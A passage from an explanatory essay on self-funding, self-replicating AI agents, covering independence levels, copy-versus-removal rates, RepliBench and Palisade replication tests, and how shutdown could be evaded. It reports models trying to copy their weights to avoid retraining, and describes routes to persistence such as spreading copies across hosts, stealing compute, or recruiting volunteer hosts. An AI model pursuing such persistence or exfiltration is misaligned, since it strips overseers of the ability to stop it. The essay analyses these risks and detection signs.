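The legal tie has loosened least. Lawyers are discussing changing the law, but the US, the EU and the UK have not done so. An agent's developer can set up a company or trust to hold the agent's money, as Ayrey did with Truth Terminal's foundation. Xu, who wants agents to be independent, concedes that such arrangements still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. If all the foundation's custodians resigned and nobody replaced them, the foundation would still own Truth Terminal's money, but nobody would have the authority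 to spend it on the bot.

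## From paying its own bills to being hard to stop

An agent can pay all its own bills and still be easy to stop. Suppose one earns $400 a month from research briefs, spends $300 on a server and model calls, and has saved $2,000 in a wallet that only it has the key to. The company that rents it the server receives complaints about unwanted email and closes the account, and the agent stops that afternoon. It can't use its $2,000 to rent another server because it is no longer running.

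To survive a shutdown, the agent would need a copy already running somewhere else. It would probably need many copies, in more places than people could shut down, to do harm on a large scale, and that is a much bigger step than breaking even.

### Four levels of independence

The four levels that Qu and colleagues describe differ most clearly in what it would take to stop the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
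|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsored | Carry out long tasks on computing and accounts that a person supplies | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | Its host closes the server |
| 3. Persistent through copies | Rent new servers, move its instructions, keys and memory there, and carry on without help | People remove copies faster than new ones appear |
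| 4. Self-adapting | Also change its methods and code when a platform blocks it or a product stops selling | No single company or government can |

Pip is at Level 1 because PawLogic supplies its computing and users still buy most of the tokens on iLands. Felix very probably covers its costs, but a company holds its money, so Felix lacks the control over its funds that Level 2 requires.

At Level 3, each copy can earn money and make further copies, so shutting one down has little effect on the rest. At Level 4, the agent also repairs itself. It repeatedly monitors its income, failures and bans, tests a change, deploys it, and reverses it if the results get worse. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unreliable today, because an agent that rewrites its own instructions can break something that used to work. A bad change adopted by all the copies could stop every one of them.

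Agents needn't gain these abilities in this order. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread for decades without earning anything.

### New copies against removals

Qu and colleagues express the condition for Level 3 as an inequality:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people shut copies down. The paper doesn't estimate either rate, so the numbers in the next table are invented. Each copy saves its surplus until it has the $150 needed to set up another. A copy with a surplus of $30 a month can pay for a new one every five months, or 0.2 a month.

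| Monthly surplus per copy | New copies per copy each month | Copies removed each month | Ten copies become, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.2 | 10% | 31 |
| $30 | 0.2 | 30% | 3 |
| $75 | 0.5 | 30% | 89 |
| $0 | 0 | 10% | 3 |

The agent in the last row breaks even. It funds itself but has no money left to make copies, so even slow removal will eventually eliminate it.

A population that grows on average can still die out early through bad luck. If copies appear and disappear independently at the rates in the first row, a population that starts with one copy has a 50 percent chance of eventually dying out (0.1 ÷ 0.2), and one that starts with ten has a chance of about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰).

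Real copies wouldn't be independent. If all ten called a model through the same account, the model provider could stop them together. Suppose this has a 10 percent chance of happening each month, and copies are removed in no other way. The average removal rate is then the same as in the first row, but the population has only a 28 percent chance of lasting a year (0.9¹²).

Growth would also reduce the surplus, because the copies would offer the same services to the same customers. In the first row, the population would stop growing once competition cut the surplus to $15 per copy. Each copy could then fund only 0.1 new copies a month, just enough to replace the ones that people removed.

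### The argument for large-scale harm

The argument that profitable agents could lead to large-scale harm has four premises:

1. Some agents earn more than they cost to run.
2. They can turn the surplus into computing without a person's help.
3. Their copies appear faster than people remove them.
4. The resulting population pursues aims that people would stop if they could.

Even if all four are true, the harm might be small. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), comes with a warning that self-copying agents could cause anything from "a minor annoyance", such as a malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

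*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that grades losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. In the mildest grade, the harm is small and easy to interrupt; in the middle grade, it is severe but easy to interrupt; and in the worst, it is severe and hard to interrupt. A population of self-funding spam agents fits none of these grades, because it would be hard to stop but not very harmful. It would reach the worst grade only if the agents did something much more harmful than sending email.

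### Whether agents earn a surplus

Felix's sales support the first premise if we leave out the value of Eliason's time and audience. Qu and colleagues mention another agent, which published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post before costs. Their source is a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent.

However, the self-reported accounts of other agents mostly show losses, and sales through x402 are tiny. Qu and colleagues themselves find limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. This is difficult partly because an agent works from its own earlier output, so mistakes build up. If it records a client's deadline as the 21st instead of the 12th, it may plan around the wrong date and lose the client and the fee.

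The premise is probably true of a few agents that do narrow work with a lot of human help. It is still untested for agents without that help.

### Turning money into computing

AISI's researchers divided replication into four skills: getting a model's weights, getting money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there beyond human control. They wrote 20 tests of these skills, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

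In the first results, from 2025, models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as finding a suitable server on a cloud company's website or sending cryptocurrency. They also sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Real people seem harder to persuade, if Sebo's unanswered emails are typical.

The models completely failed the kind of identity check that banks use. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system without "human enablers", though it expected scores on that test to improve.

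An agent with a surplus could try to hire such a person. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a site where agents can already pay people to do physical tasks. But if the agent relied on a hired helper's account, the helper could close it at any time, so the agent would depend on a new sponsor.

In 2026, reports circulated that one agent had bought a server and model credits for another. The claim goes back to Alby, which makes bitcoin wallet software. In a post promoting an interview, Alby said the agent was the first to have "spawned a 'child' bot" and paid for its own infrastructure in bitcoin. It named the sellers as PayPerQ, which sells access to models, and LNVPS, which rents out servers.

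Alby's post calls this an experiment and doesn't say that the agent had earned the bitcoin. Roland, the man who gave the interview, had built the agent with OpenClaw as a personal assistant for jobs such as email and research. People who connect an agent to Alby's software run the wallet themselves and limit what the agent can spend, so the bitcoin very probably came from Roland or Alby.

Alby, which also has a product to sell, writes in *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw the fast and secure way* that a wallet turns an agent into "a sovereign participant in the global economy". An agent that spends its owner's bitcoin is still at Level 1. But if the purchase happened as described, it is modest evidence for the second premise, because the agent could turn money into a running copy, apparently without an identity check, even though it had no money of its own.

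### How well agents copy themselves

People worried about agents that copy themselves well before agents could do it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat.

Since then, models have become much better at the component skills. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on those 11. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because an agent would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

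Using all four skills in sequence is much harder than using any one of them. An agent with a 60 percent chance at each skill would succeed at all four about 13 percent of the time. The models' actual scores were highest for obtaining money and computing power, and lowest for installing copies and keeping them running, the skills that separate Level 3 from Level 2.

The tests can mislead in other ways. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, and refuse to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated. A refusal lowers a model's score even if the model has the skill.

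While these scores were rising, two leading AI companies gave replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated a model's ability to copy itself as a reason to require stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may think that other skills, such as hacking, are better warning signs.

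Official assessments published in 2026 rely mostly on older models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems have kept running despite attempts to stop them only in certain laboratory settings, and current models can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report's replication scores are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their developers had replaced before it came out in February.

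Uuk and colleagues published their review in October, but they stopped looking for studies in August 2025. They call the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. In one, models often copied themselves when they already had access to the destination. The other, the original RepliBench paper, found that models still lacked some of the necessary skills. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability.

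### A test of the whole sequence

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. They told an agent to break into a deliberately insecure computer and install a working language model on it, along with the software that makes the model an agent.

Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 such runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Both Claude models installed an open model instead of themselves, because their own weights stay on Anthropic's computers. GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of the runs it attempted but refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in about 15 percent of all runs.

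The copies could also copy themselves. In one trial using rented machines on three continents, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the first machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and didn't intervene after that.

This is the strongest evidence for the third premise, though the researchers made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each target had one simple weakness and no other defences, and the agent knew where to find it. Each target also needed a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Agents did break into real companies' systems in the laboratory incidents of 2026, so weak targets can't explain all the success in the test.

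Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took with the median of 10 days companies take to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour and a success rate of 6 percent, a single copy would make about 14 others in 10 days if it always had a suitable new target. It is unlikely to have one every hour, so the shortage of targets would limit its growth far more than the copying time. The owner of an expensive graphics processor might also notice someone else using it much sooner than 10 days.

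All these results are better evidence of how fast agents can make copies than of how fast people could remove them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that includes both copying and removal. An agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it, and the researchers watch whether the agent responds by copying itself. But the automated process is predictable, whereas a security team can learn what the copies have in common and look for all of them at once.

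Uuk and colleagues point out that such research is limited because the most realistic test would be to release a self-copying agent onto the internet and try to remove it, which no responsible researcher would do. The third premise may therefore remain uncertain until someone releases such an agent, on purpose or by accident.

### What the copies would do

A population of copies is a problem only if people want to stop what it does. Some experiments suggest that models will copy themselves against their developers' wishes. In one cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when the service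 they were running came under pressure.

In both experiments, the researchers created a situation that gave the model a reason to copy itself. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as scores rose. The evidence that today's models would copy themselves unprompted is therefore weak.

But the fourth premise doesn't require a model to want independence. A developer could tell an agent to maximise its revenue and then lose control of it. Money and more copies of itself would help the agent reach that goal, as they would with most goals. Qu and colleagues warn that such an agent might discover that fraud or spam pays better than honest work, and drift toward it without anyone intending that. They think good safety training would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an agent might take extra computing power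 simply because developers train agents to be aggressive about solving the problems they receive.

People could also choose harmful aims for the agents. Air and colleagues distinguish the threat of deliberate release by criminals or governments from that of an agent acting on its own initiative, and consider deliberate release easier to bring about. Someone who uses an open model already has its weights, whereas a commercial model acting by itself would have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need much more powerful hardware to run them.

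The fourth premise is therefore more plausible if a person sets the harmful goal. But a criminal who builds such a population of agents would normally want to collect its income. The agents would then be earning for the criminal, at least until the police arrested the criminal and the agents kept running.

### Computing without money

One objection to the argument is that an agent could be dangerous even if the first two premises don't hold, because it could steal computing power, as the agents in Air and colleagues' test did. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers released an AI-driven worm from one machine into an isolated network. Individual copies often failed to break into a target, but other copies kept returning to the difficult targets until one succeeded, which made the population as a whole more resilient.

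An agent could also keep running without earning money if it found people willing to host it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that as people become emotionally attached to AI systems, some may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons, though nobody knows how many would. Air and colleagues note that the smaller models in their test could run on powerful home computers. A computer that draws 500 watts around the clock uses 360 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a volunteer would pay about $60 for that electricity.

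If several hundred volunteers sponsored an agent by each hosting a copy, each could switch off only their own, so the population could persist without funding itself. An email in which an agent asks the reader to keep a copy of it running may therefore be more worrying than one in which it asks for $20.

The source of the computing affects both sides of the inequality:

| Source of computing | What limits new copies | Who has a reason to remove them |
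|---|---|---|
| Honest earnings | The surplus each copy makes | A host, if the agent breaks its rules or stops paying |
| Theft | The number of poorly protected machines that can run the model | Every owner, as well as security companies and police |
| Willing hosts | The number of volunteers with suitable computers | Neighbours of the project, such as people it harms, and volunteers who change their minds |

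An agent could copy itself much faster by stealing than by selling research briefs, but theft gives every victim a reason to look for the copies. An agent that earns money honestly would spread more slowly, but its host would have little reason to object to a customer that pays on time. Honest income is therefore most useful to an agent that needs to avoid attention for a long time.

### Cutting off a paying customer

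Money may not be enough to make an agent hard to stop, because the companies it depends on can refuse a customer who pays in full. If a hundred copies of an agent use the same closed model, the company that owns the model may be able to cut them all off. Copies that run an open model avoid that risk, but the companies hosting them can still close their accounts.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread its copies across several companies and countries, so central control would affect how common such agents are but wouldn't rule them out. Spreading copies protects an agent less if the companies hosting them share information. Suppose five hosts each run 20 copies. If one host closes its accounts, 80 copies remain. But if the hosts share information about the wallet that paid for the copies, one report could lead to the removal of all 100.

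The companies would also need to recognise the agent. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing. Ordinary businesses also buy servers automatically, often many at once when they are busy, so a strict rule would block legitimate customers. A few inconspicuous copies would be hard to distinguish from those customers, but they couldn't do much. As the number of copies grew, so would the purchases, complaints and shared payment records connecting them.

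### How near such agents are

Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are a "near-term possibility" because most of the parts already exist: wallets, cloud services, ways to earn money online and software that updates itself. They don't give a date or probability.

They answer five opposing views. They use their points about developers' motives to answer the view that nobody has a reason to give up control, and their points about spreading copies across hosts to answer the view that central control will prevent such agents. They answer the view that agents can't earn enough by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field.

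On regulation, Qu and colleagues reply that legal liability deters only people a court can identify, and may not deter those who act from ideology or malice. In response to the view that a few such agents wouldn't matter much, they say that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also began on the fringe and had lasting effects.

These replies are mostly reasonable, but they show that such agents are possible, not that they are near. Qu and colleagues concede that the objection about earnings is "valid near-term" and helps explain why no complete self-sovereign agent exists yet. The comparison with botnets better supports the worry about theft, because botnets became large by using other people's computers, and their operators didn't have to rent each machine out of honest profits.

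The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much independence people mean. A developer could probably release an agent in the near term that holds its own money and tries to copy itself. For a population of agents to keep growing on honest income while companies try to remove it, it would need a much larger surplus than most known agents earn. Theft could let a population spread before agents become profitable, so Air and colleagues' results are more worrying than any of the sales figures.

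### Signs of each step

An agent would count as having moved from Level 1 to Level 2 if audited accounts showed that it had paid the full price of its model, server and tools for several months, using money that came from strangers and that only the agent could spend. A rising wallet balance wouldn't be enough evidence, because the operator might be paying the bills or sending the money.

The step to Level 3 would be visible when a host shut the agent down. If a copy continued the same work on another company's server, using an account the agent had opened and paid for itself, the agent would have survived without its operator. One recovery could be luck, so stronger evidence would be a count of active copies that stayed level or rose for months while several companies were removing them. Investigators would also have to rule out an operator secretly restarting the agent each time.

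Level 4 would be the hardest to confirm. The clearest sign would be a population of agents that lost its main source of income, for example because a marketplace banned it, then recovered by developing a different service and changing its own code. If its developer had sent out the update, the agents would still depend on that person, and arresting or persuading the developer might be enough to prevent them from recovering from the next ban.
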